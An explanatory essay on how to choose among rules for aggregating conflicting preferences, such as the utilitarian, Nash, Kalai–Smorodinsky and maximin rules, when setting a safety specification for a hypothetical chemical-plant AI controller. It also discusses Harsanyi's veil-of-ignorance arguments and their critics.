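# Choosing the Rule for Combining Conflicting Preferences: the Veil of Ignorance and Agreement at the Meta-Level

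## What does an aggregation rule decide, and why is choosing one a value judgement?

An aggregation rule takes several people's preferences over a set of options and returns one option. Majority voting is the most familiar example. Economists and philosophers have devised many others, some in social choice theory, which grew out of the study of elections, and some in bargaining theory, which studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but want different ones. A rule lets people decide without first persuading one another. But two reasonable rules can return different options from the same preferences, so somebody has to choose the rule too. People can do this by asking what they would want if they did not know who they were, or by trying to agree on a rule while knowing who they are.

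Designers of AI systems face this problem when they define what counts as safe. A safety specification is a formal statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about, which people can use to check the system's behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes it as one of three parts of a safety guarantee. The other two are a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier, which certifies that those effects stay within the specification.

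The specification for a driverless car might contain traffic rules and limits on physical harm, and one for automated medical research might cap how dangerous a newly identified molecule may be. The authors hold that collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk a specification allows, and they note that people disagree about edge cases of "harm". Participants may well still want different limits after deliberating, but the system can run under only one specification at a time.

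### Four specifications and four rules

The operator of a hypothetical chemical plant wants an AI controller to run part of the process. The operator and the people who live nearby must first adopt a safety specification for the controller. They have four candidates, from S1, which leaves the controller the most freedom, to S4, which leaves it the least. They must adopt one of the four unchanged and cannot draw lots. If they can't agree, the plant keeps its present controller.

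A utility is a number that represents how much a party prefers an option, with higher numbers for preferred options. Bargaining theorists usually let the numbers represent preferences over gambles too, so that a fair coin toss between two options is worth the average of their utilities. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Here it is (0, 0), so every figure below is a gain over the present controller. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent.

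| Specification | Operator's gain | Residents' gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Smaller fraction of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 40 | 2 | **42** | 80 | 2 | 0.13 |
| S2 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 270 | 10 | **0.67** |
| S3 | 20 | 14 | 34 | **280** | 14 | 0.50 |
| S4 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 225 | **15** | 0.38 |

Write $u_i(x)$ for party *i*'s utility from option *x*, $d_i$ for its utility at the disagreement point, and $b_i$ for the most it could get from any option that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. The four rules are then:

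- The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum of utilities: $\max_x \sum_i u_i(x)$.
- The Nash rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point: $\max_x \prod_i (u_i(x) - d_i)$.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule (1975) gives each party as nearly as possible the same fraction of the most it could have gained: $\max_x \min_i \frac{u_i(x) - d_i}{b_i - d_i}$.
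- The maximin rule picks the option whose worst-off party is best off: $\max_x \min_i u_i(x)$. Bargaining theorists apply it to gains, $u_i(x) - d_i$, and call it egalitarian. With a disagreement point of (0, 0) the two versions coincide.

The utilitarian rule picks S1, where the gains add up to 42. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks S2, where each side gets about two thirds of its best possible result (27 out of 40 for the operator, 10 out of 15 for the residents). The Nash rule narrowly picks S3, where the product of the gains is 280, compared with 270 for S2. The maximin rule picks S4. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the utilitarian and maximin rules depend on treating a unit of the operator's utility as comparable with a unit of the residents'.

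The ban on lotteries might be what makes the rules disagree, since the classical theory allows lotteries. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both require a convex set of possible utilities, which in effect means that whenever two agreements are available, so is any gamble between them. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema and may agree to toss a coin. Four specifications without gambles do not form a convex set, but the formulas still work on a list of four. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) extended the theoretical case for the Nash rule to finite lists.

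Letting the operator and the residents draw lots would change little. The utilitarian rule would still select S1, and the maximin rule would still select S4. The Nash rule would select a draw with about a one-in-three chance of S2 and a two-in-three chance of S3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would select a draw with about a 98% chance of S2.

### What the disagreement point contributes

Under some of the rules, the outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the law let the operator run the new controller in a limited way without the residents' consent, and this were worth 10 to the operator and nothing to the residents. The disagreement point would move to (10, 0), with the four specifications unchanged. The Nash products would become 60, 170, 140 and 75, so the rule would pick S2 instead of S3. The operator would get a better agreement because it would lose less if negotiations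 broke down.

The utilitarian rule still picks S1, because subtracting the disagreement utilities takes the same constant off every sum and so cannot change which is largest. If the residents' figure under S1 were −2 instead of 2, S1 would leave them worse off than the present controller does. The sum would be 38, still the highest in the table, so the rule would pick S1 even though the residents would refuse it if they could. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this is why bargaining theorists do not usually count the utilitarian sum as a bargaining solution. Kıbrıs mentions the usual repair, which is to apply the rule only to options that everyone prefers to disagreement.

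People disagree about whether a party's ability to walk away should affect what it gets, so we cannot conclude that the utilitarian rule is defective and the Nash rule sound. A resident could reasonably object that the operator's legal position is an accident of the statute's wording and has no bearing on how safe the plant should be. The operator could reply that an agreement will not last if it ignores what the parties can do without it.

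### Why the table cannot choose the rule

The table already contains everything the four rules take into account about the specifications. Finding out more about the plant might change the numbers, but the rules can still disagree once the numbers are right. They disagree about how much gain to one party makes up for a given loss to the other.

In a move from S4 to S3, the residents lose 1 and the operator gains 5. The utilitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all favour this move, but the maximin rule does not. The maximin rule would still pick S4 however much the operator gained, even if it got 2,000 under S3 instead of 20, because the residents would remain the worse-off party and their 14 is less than 15. In a move from S2 to S1, the operator gains 13 and the residents lose 8 out of 10. The utilitarian rule treats this as a net improvement of 5. The Nash rule compares proportions,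 and an increase of about half for the operator does not make up for a loss of four fifths for the residents. No measurement could show that one of these ways of weighing gains against losses is correct, because each is a view about how much a loss to the party with less should count.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) connects the rules to traditions in moral philosophy. It treats the sum as the consequentialist way of combining values, where the total amount of good matters, and the product as a contractualist way, which starts from what the parties could agree to. Anyone who uses one of these rules to choose between S1 and S3 takes a side between the two traditions, even if they don't think of it in those terms.

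Kıbrıs distinguishes two interpretations of a bargaining rule, and on one of them the rule is not a value judgement. On that interpretation, which was Nash's own, the rule describes the outcome that rational bargainers will reach, and one should judge it by how well it matches real negotiations. On the other, the rule prescribes an outcome, as an arbitrator does. If the question were what the operator and the residents will end up signing, evidence could in principle decide between the rules. But the question for a safety specification is usually which rule they ought to adopt. An accurate forecast would leave that open, since the stronger party may simply have imposed its terms on the weaker one.

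Impartiality alone settles some cases. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second pair, but no rule that ignores which player is which would select it, because even with the names swapped, (11, 1) is worse for both than (15, 10). The same test, comparing larger gains with larger gains and smaller with smaller, rules out none of the four specifications. Their larger gains are 40, 27, 20 and 15, and their smaller gains are 2, 10, 14 and 15, so switching from one specification to another always raises one gain and lowers the other.

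Rules disagree in other cases too. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players must choose the same concert, with payoffs of (4, 1) if both go to Bach, (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky and nothing if they split up. The utilitarian rule picks Bach and the egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky. The Nash rule picks a fair coin toss between the two, because its expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while the product for either concert is 4.

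### Disagreeing about outcomes and disagreeing about rules

The operator wants S1 and the residents want S4, so they disagree about outcomes. If the operator also thinks the utilitarian rule is the right way to settle such matters and the residents think the maximin rule is, they disagree about rules as well. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning disagreement over the principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit everybody.

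People can have either disagreement without the other. Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, insists that judging a procedure right is different from liking its outcome. His example is a voter who thinks the Borda count, which scores candidates by their places in everyone's rankings, is the right method but knows that their own favourite would do better under plurality voting. A resident of the plant's neighbourhood could likewise believe in the utilitarian rule and accept that it leaves the residents with 2.

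*Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) describes the reverse case, in which three friends agree on a restaurant without agreeing on a principle for choosing it. One accepts the choice because the majority wants it. Another accepts it because the two who favour it feel far more strongly than the one who does not, and the third simply likes the food.

Disagreement about rules can leave a group worse off than disagreement about outcomes. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a group that votes on whether to replace the status quo and can set the required majority anywhere from one half to unanimity. They ask how many members will accept the decision in the worst case. If members care only about the result, simple majority rule satisfies at least half of them. If members care only about the rule, and each accepts just one threshold, a group of a hundred can split across fifty thresholds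 and can be sure of satisfying only two people. Real groups would presumably cluster around a few familiar thresholds, so more people would be satisfied than this minimum.

### Which rule chooses the rule?

The obvious way to settle a disagreement about rules is to use another rule, but that rule must also be chosen. Plott remarked in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* that the question of how to determine the rule for determining a rule has "the flavor of an infinite regress". The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock met the same difficulty in *The Calculus of Consent* and turned to unanimity to escape it.

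The plant shows how the regress works. Suppose the operator and the residents each value a rule only for the specification it would give them. The utilitarian rule is then worth (40, 2) to them, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule (27, 10), the Nash rule (20, 14) and the maximin rule (15, 15), the same numbers as in the table. If the utilitarian rule is used to choose among the four rules, it selects itself, and the same is true of the other three. Going up another level gives the same numbers again. Requiring unanimity does not settle the choice either while the parties look only at results, because the operator and the residents rank the four rules in opposite orders.

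Dietrich adds that the higher question may be harder than the original one. Procedures are usually more numerous and more complicated than options, and people who could not agree on a procedure are unlikely to agree on a procedure for choosing it. His own proposal avoids the higher question. Each person names the procedure they judge right, and the group adopts the option those procedures return most often. If four people each backed a different one of the four rules, the plant would have a four-way tie. Dietrich also concedes that people could easily manipulate the method by misreporting which procedure they believe in.

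Abramowitz and Mattei think the fear of regress is unfounded. They expect people's preferences about rules, and about rules for choosing rules, to follow from a few principles and so to be simple and coherent at every level. That seems plausible for any one person, but it does not make two people agree, since a consistent utilitarian and a consistent egalitarian can disagree at every level. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) discusses a condition, due to Suzuki and Horita, under which the regress is harmless. The condition holds when every rule for choosing the rule, and every rule for choosing that one, leads in the end to the same outcome. The plant example fails this condition because there are four outcomes at each level.

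The veil of ignorance is meant to stop the regress by removing the conflict of interest. Someone who must choose a rule without knowing whether they will be the operator or a resident has no reason to favour either, and if everyone behind the veil reasons alike, one person's choice can stand for everyone's. The economist John Harsanyi used this argument to defend the utilitarian rule, and the philosopher John Rawls used it to defend maximin. In agreement at the meta-level, the parties know who they are and bargain, vote or reason about the rule itself. This can succeed only if they care about something in a rule besides the specification it produces, or cannot foresee which specification it will produce.

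## How does Harsanyi get from not knowing who you are to the utilitarian rule?

Someone behind the veil faces a gamble over who they will turn out to be, and Harsanyi evaluated it as economists evaluate any other gamble. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The axioms require that the person can rank any two gambles and ranks them consistently, that adding the same chance of something else to both gambles doesn't change their ranking (independence), and that no outcome is so bad that the person would refuse even the tiniest risk of it (continuity). *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi, 1953) applied this theory to moral judgement.

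### The impartial observer

In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) give the example of a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. An outsider can't tell whether the recommendation is impartial unless the person doesn't know their own income or anything else that might bias them.

In its mature form, Harsanyi's argument has four premises:

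1. One social state is better than another if an observer who did not know which member of society they were would prefer it.
2. The observer has an equal chance of being each member.
3. When the observer imagines being a particular member, they take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.
4. The observer and all the members satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

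It follows that the observer ranks social states by the average of the members' utilities:

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(x)$$

Harsanyi's 1953 note lacked the principle of acceptance. He first mentioned it in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977, according to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). The economist William Vickrey had published a similar argument in 1945, also without the principle. He imagined people choosing which economy to join, with an equal chance of landing in anyone's position but keeping their own tastes. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) points out that Vickrey then reaches a utilitarian formula only by assuming that everyone has the same preferences over income gambles. Mongin also doubts that people who judge every position by their own tastes are being impartial.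 For example, a plant operator who doesn't mind chemical smells could imagine living next to the plant and still miss most of what the residents object to.

In the chemical plant example, we can treat the residents as one person for now. Under S1 the observer has an equal chance of gaining 40 or 2, which is worth 21. S2 is worth 18.5, S3 17 and S4 15, so the observer chooses S1. The average is half the sum, so it always ranks the specifications in the same order as the utilitarian rule.

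The principle of acceptance brings the operator's and the residents' own utilities into this calculation. When the observer imagines being the operator, they must rank every gamble exactly as the operator does. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So the observer's utility for being the operator is the operator's own utility, multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant. These shifts are the same for every specification the observer considers, so they don't affect the comparison.

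The multipliers remain, and they depend on how the observer compares being the operator in one situation with being a resident in another, which economists call an extended preference. The figure of 21 rests on the assumption that the observer values a unit on the operator's scale the same as a unit on the residents'. Harsanyi needed a further claim about how alike people are to argue that all observers would make such comparisons in the same way.

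### The equal chance

Mongin divides the move from impartiality to equal chances into two steps. An impartial observer must be ignorant of their identity, and an observer who is ignorant of their identity must treat every identity as equally likely. He thinks that neither step is logically compelling and that the second is especially weak. It relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which we assign equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one possibility likelier than another. Critics have attacked this principle for almost as long as it has existed. Not knowing who you are is different from knowing that a fair draw will decide it.

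Rawls concluded that the parties should not use probabilities. Mongin keeps them but lets each observer have their own, which need not be equal. The economist Edi Karni independently proposed a similar scheme. The observer still maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights are now that observer's personal probabilities. Mongin and Pivato call the result the difficulty of the "many impartial observers", because there are as many social rankings as there are probability distributions an observer might hold. Without an argument for one distribution, the theorem does not determine which ranking is right.

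A defender of Harsanyi can avoid Laplace's principle by making the equal chance part of the definition of impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this and find the premise plausible because it expresses the idea that nobody counts for more than anyone else. Mongin and Pivato object that this defeats the purpose of the construction, which was to derive as much as possible from the observer's ignorance and as little as possible from ethical assumptions. They seem right that the argument then proves less, because equal weight for each person becomes a premise instead of a conclusion, though few of Harsanyi's opponents would reject that premise. The theorem still has to establish that the observer should add up the utilities, which is the part egalitarians dispute.

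The equal chance also applies to each person, not to each party. Suppose that the plant has one operator and nine residents, and that each resident has the gains in the table. The observer now has a one-in-ten chance of being the operator. S1 is worth 5.8, S2 is worth 11.7, S3 is worth 14.6 and S4 is worth 15, so the observer chooses S4. The earlier choice of S1 depended on counting a whole neighbourhood as one person. Anyone who uses the veil to choose between specifications first has to decide who is behind it.

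### The aggregation theorem

Two years later, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that uses no veil and no imaginary observer. It concerns rankings of social prospects, which are gambles over social outcomes. The argument assumes that each individual's ranking and society's ranking all satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also assumes the Pareto principle: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. Harsanyi concludes that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

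Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people who are sharing out fruit, and it carries over to the plant. Write (20, 14) for an outcome in which the operator gains 20 and the residents gain 14, as under S3. Compare two tosses of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | (20, 14) | (0, 0) |
| Split toss | (20, 0) | (0, 14) |

The operator has an even chance of gaining 20 in either toss, and the residents have an even chance of gaining 14. Neither party has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by unanimity society must be indifferent between them. Since society maximises expected utility, the two tosses must have the same expected social utility:

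$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(20,14) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(20,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,14)$$

If we set W(0, 0) to zero and double both sides, we get W(20, 14) = W(20, 0) + W(0, 14). So the social value of S3 is the value of the operator's gain alone plus the value of the residents' gain alone.

Each of these parts must also be proportional to that party's own utility. In a choice that affects only the operator, unanimity requires society to rank the options as the operator does. The operator regards a sure gain of 20 as exactly as good as an even chance of 40, so W(20, 0) must be half of W(40, 0). The same reasoning works for any gain and for the residents, so social utility is some number times the operator's utility plus some number times the residents'.

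The premises exclude the other rules from the first section, at least as ways of measuring social utility. If social utility were the product of gains, the shared toss would have an expected value of 140 and the split toss 0, although neither party minds which one takes place. If it were the smaller gain, the values would be 7 and 0.

The proof assumes outcomes like (20, 0), which no actual specification produces. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because a moral theory can rank situations that are merely possible. Mathematicians have also proved versions of the theorem without it, but the weights in those versions are no longer unique.

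The weights come from society's own ranking. The operator's weight depends on how good society thinks it would be for the operator to gain 40 while the residents gain nothing, and the residents' weight depends on the reverse case. Nothing in the three premises settles how good either would be. For the plant, different weights can lead to any of the four specifications:

| Weight on the residents' utility, if the operator's is 1 | Best specification |
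|---|---|
| Below 1.625 | S1 |
| Between 1.625 and 1.75 | S2 |
| Between 1.75 and 5 | S3 |
| Above 5 | S4 |

One can always remove the weights by changing the units of each party's utility, but this only moves the value judgement into the choice of units. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that he established at most weighted utilitarianism.

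Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding the impartiality principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can compare levels of well-being between people. Harsanyi argued that a society which satisfies the premises acts as if it made such comparisons, whether or not the facts support them, much as a rational gambler acts as if assigning probabilities to events. That is true, but two societies could satisfy the premises with different weights, and Harsanyi's argument gives neither society a reason to change its weights.

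The unanimity premise has a weakness that matters particularly for safety specifications. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Mongin and Pivato explain that it no longer holds when people disagree about those probabilities, as they usually do outside games of chance. Suppose a specification shuts the plant down whenever a certain sensor fails. The operator might welcome it because they expect the sensor to fail rarely, while the residents welcome it because they expect frequent shutdowns. Both support the specification, but at least one of them is wrong about the sensor. Some philosophers and economists hold that society should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, and on that view it need not respect this kind of unanimity.

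### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Even if we grant every premise of both theorems, their conclusion may not be utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Harsanyi's theorems are about von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a number that economists construct from preferences over gambles. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed it. They argue that a person's utility rises whenever their welfare does, but nothing in decision theory shows that it rises in proportion.

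Suppose the figures in the plant table measured welfare, and both parties were cautious about gambling with it, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was the square root of their welfare. Under Harsanyi's theorems, society would then add up the square roots. The totals are 7.74 for S1, 8.36 for S2, 8.21 for S3 and 7.75 for S4, so society would choose S2, while a utilitarian in the older sense, who adds up welfare itself, would still choose S1. Adding up square roots gives more weight to gains for people who have less, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Someone can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises without being a utilitarian in the older sense.

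Harsanyi did not think this was a real possibility. He replied that anyone who always maximises the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is a utilitarian in disguise, even if they refuse to call those utilities welfare. He described Sen's proposal as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he failed to grasp Sen's point, though she argues that he had good reason not to.

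One way to close the gap is to assume Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has the higher expected welfare. Utility would then be proportional to welfare, apart from a constant, and the theorems would yield utilitarianism. But the hypothesis implies that a person should be indifferent between keeping their present welfare and an even gamble that either doubles it or leaves them with none, which few people would accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given Harsanyi's other premises and impartiality, everybody must have the same attitude to risk in welfare, and risk neutrality is the natural one to share because it is symmetrical. This defence seems weak, since everybody could instead be moderately cautious and still satisfy the same premises.

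Greaves herself defends Harsanyi by arguing that "welfare" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. We can often tell that one life is going better than another even when there is no fact about whether it is going twice as well. She compares this to boxes in a warehouse, where we may know which is bigger without having settled whether "twice the size" refers to length, area or volume. If she is right, Sen's objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and then proved something about it, rather than confusing two quantities.

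There are rival ways to make the word precise, though. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in one condition are worth one year in good health. If such a method specifies the word differently, someone who thinks the method captures what matters in a life will see the disagreement as more than verbal. Greaves's argument clears Harsanyi of a mistake, but it does not show that anyone must adopt his scale.

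### Diamond's objection: fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a short comment on the 1955 paper, objected to applying the independence axiom to society. Suppose two patients need the only kidney machine, and getting it is worth 1 while going without is worth 0. A hospital could give the machine to the first patient or toss a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. But Harsanyi's observer values the two options equally. If the first patient simply gets the machine, the observer has a half chance of being that patient, which is worth ½. If the hospital tosses a coin, the observer has a half chance of getting the machine whichever patient they turn out to be, which is also worth ½.

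Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. In 1975 he added that even if they do, another is unnecessary, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being each person. Diamond's supporters can answer that no such lottery took place. The second patient never had a chance of being the first, but would have had a real chance if a coin had been tossed. But anyone who accepts the veil as a test of justice already cares about imaginary chances, and needs a reason to discount them here.

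Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2010, build this disagreement into the theorem. They separate accidents of birth, which are the observer's imaginary chances of being one person or another, from life chances, which are the real risks that people face once they are someone. They keep the principle of acceptance. Each individual satisfies independence for life chances, and the observer satisfies it for accidents of birth. They also assume that whenever one person prefers one gamble to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. From these premises they derive a more general formula:

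$$V = \sum_i z_i\,\varphi_i\big(U_i\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the observer's probability of being person *i*, $U_i$ is that person's expected utility, and $\varphi_i$ is an increasing function that may be curved. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every $\varphi_i$ is concave, meaning it flattens out as utility rises. If the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of chance, each $\varphi_i$ is a straight line and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. Harsanyi implicitly assumed this indifference by applying the independence axiom to mixtures of both kinds of chance at once.

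If $\varphi$ is the square root, the observer values giving the machine to the first patient outright at ½. The coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of ½, whose square root is about 0.71, so the observer prefers the toss. $\varphi$ can also differ between people. If the first patient is more comfortable with risk than the second, the observer can prefer to face the coin toss as the first patient rather than as the second, which Harsanyi's formula does not allow.

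The general formula does not always favour lotteries. Grant and colleagues describe a society where everyone hates risk but the observer hardly minds it. This observer would rather have people's fates settled by the time they are born, to spare them the anxiety of real gambles.

The philosopher John Broome proposed another way to accommodate Diamond's objection. He includes how the machine is allocated in the description of the outcome, so getting it through a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it by decree. The hospital can then prefer the coin toss without violating the independence axiom, and Harsanyi's theorems still apply. But almost any preference can satisfy the axioms if we describe outcomes finely enough, so the axioms rule out much less than they appeared to.

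The formula of Grant and colleagues has a similar drawback, which appears in the plant example even without lotteries. If $\varphi$ is the square root for both parties and the observer has an equal chance of being either, the observer chooses S2. If $\varphi$ is the logarithm, the observer ranks the specifications by the product of the gains and chooses S3, as under the Nash rule. Their axioms allow both functions, so an observer who accepts Diamond's objection needs a further reason to choose between S2 and S3.

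## How can one person's utility be compared with another's behind the veil?

A party's preferences do not determine the unit of its utility scale, so we can multiply all the residents' utilities in the plant table by ten without misrepresenting what they want. The utilities for S1 to S4 then become (40, 20), (27, 100), (20, 140) and (15, 150). The utilitarian rule's choice changes from S1 to S4, and the maximin rule's from S4 to S2. The Nash rule still picks S3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still picks S2.

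The zero point isn't fixed either. Suppose we keep the unit the same and add 12 to every utility the residents have, including the one they get under the present controller. The utilitarian rule still selects S1, because every sum rises by 12. The maximin rule now selects S2, because the operator has become the worse-off party under S3 and S4.

These two changes correspond to what Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call level comparisons and unit comparisons. A level comparison concerns who is better off. For example, we judge that most people alive today are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A unit comparison concerns who gains or loses more. Someone who gives five dollars towards a child's mosquito net presumably believes the child's expected gain is larger than their own loss.

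| Rule | Comparison it needs | Original table | Residents' utilities × 10 | Residents' utilities + 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Units | S1 | S4 | S1 |
| Maximin, applied to utilities | Levels | S4 | S2 | S2 |
| Maximin, applied to gains | Units | S4 | S2 | S4 |
| Nash | None | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | S2 | S2 | S2 |

The Nash rule needs no comparison because multiplying one party's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each gain by the most that the same party could have gained, so a factor of ten would cancel. But a person behind the veil cannot avoid comparisons by favouring one of these rules, because they have to weigh the prospect of being the operator against the prospect of being a resident before they can favour any rule.

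### Preferring to be someone else

The philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen tried to base the comparison on judgements such as that I would rather be you in one situation than somebody else in another. Arrow called this extended sympathy. Such a judgement expresses an extended preference, and a person who has extended preferences over gambles thereby makes both kinds of comparison.

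An observer who would rather be the operator than a resident under S4 directly ranks the operator's utility level higher. Units can be compared through a choice between two gambles, each with an even chance of being the operator or a resident (again treating the residents as one person). In the first, the observer gets S1 if they are the operator and keeps the present controller if they are a resident. In the second, they keep the present controller if they are the operator and get S4 if they are a resident. An observer who is indifferent between the gambles treats the operator's gain of 40 as equal to the residents' gain of 15. One unit of the residents' utility is then worth about 2.67 units of the operator's, and S3 has the highest weighted sum.

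Both gambles give the observer an equal chance of being each person. In 1998 Karni and Weymark proved a version of Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem in which the observer has to rank only gambles of this kind. Their observer never has to decide whether it is better to be the operator than a resident. This suits the utilitarian rule, which doesn't use utility levels. But the observer still needs an exchange rate between the two parties' utilities, and another observer might have a different one.

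### Would everyone compare alike?

Harsanyi thought that all observers would ultimately agree. His similarity postulate holds that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. Suppose one observer would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi believed that they only appear to disagree, because the descriptions of the two lives omit what causes people to have such tastes. He argued that the same psychological laws connect everyone's genes and history to their preferences, so both observers would rank the two lives the same way if the descriptions included those causes.

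Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, rejects the last step. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with an adviser's characteristics, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't care much about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he cares about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the causes of both sets of tastes makes no difference, because each person still compares the two lives using values that come from their own history.

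He locates the mistake in what a psychological law can express. Suppose that people's preferences between comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depend on their age (*t*). Either of these formulas could represent them:

$$U = \tfrac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\tfrac{t}{100}\right)\log e \qquad\quad V = \log c + \left(\tfrac{100}{t}-1\right)\log e$$

At any given age, *V* is just *U* multiplied by 100/*t*, so the two formulas rank combinations of comfort and excitement identically. For someone with 8 units of comfort and 2 of excitement, using logarithms to base 2, *U* rises from 1.4 to 2 between the ages of 20 and 50, while *V* falls from 7 to 4. Neither change means anything, because the formulas describe only what a person prefers at each age, not which age the person would prefer to be. Harsanyi's laws have the same limitation. We could use them to work out how someone with the operator's history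 ranks the specifications and how someone with a resident's history does, but not which of the two it is better to be.

According to Broome, several philosophers, including Alfred MacKay in 1986, had already examined the causal argument without raising this objection. The objection seems decisive against the causal argument, but Harsanyi's discussion also contains another argument. If I took on all of a resident's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for the resident. The same is true for any other observer. Broome accepts all of this and objects only to the further claim that everyone must therefore prefer the same life. That claim requires people to prefer whichever life is better, which is true at most of people who are rational and well informed, and he sees no reason to think that either the academic or the adviser is irrational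 or ignorant. He also doubts that there is a fact about which of their lives is better.

Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that interpersonal comparisons are impossible if all information about well-being has to come from preferences. He treats this as a reason to give up that restriction, not the comparisons.

### Does the observer have to accept other people's tastes?

Greaves and Lederman extend Broome's example to the principle of acceptance, by which an observer who imagines being someone takes on that person's tastes. Olga, an academic, might think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with those tastes. She would then prefer that, if she had a banker's tastes, they be frustrated. Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumer sovereignty, meaning that a person's own preferences determine what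 is in their interests. Greaves and Lederman reply that one can respect a person's choices without sharing them. Quinn can be happy for Petra to order whatever she likes at a restaurant and still prefer that, if he were Petra, he would eat the fish.

Giving up the principle causes trouble, though. Both parties at the plant prefer S3 to the present controller. Suppose everyone, including the operator and the residents, would rather be the operator under the present controller than a resident under S3, and would also rather be a resident under the present controller than the operator under S3. If we respect what each party prefers for itself and whatever everyone agrees on, we get this ranking, from best to worst:

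1. The operator under S3
2. The operator under the present controller
3. A resident under S3
4. A resident under the present controller
5. The operator under S3

The ranking is cyclic. The principle of acceptance rules this case out, because the operator's extended preferences imply that a resident would be better off without S3, contrary to the residents' own preferences.

Greaves and Lederman consider two ways of making the principle a requirement of rationality. The first requires people to prefer one life to another whenever it is in fact at least as good, but lets them differ where neither life is better. A single rational dissenter is then enough to make two lives incomparable. The second requires everyone's preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. They find this circular, because those preferences are also supposed to determine the facts. It also has the odd result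 that Robert's rational preferences could depend on whether Sarah exists, because he has to agree with her.

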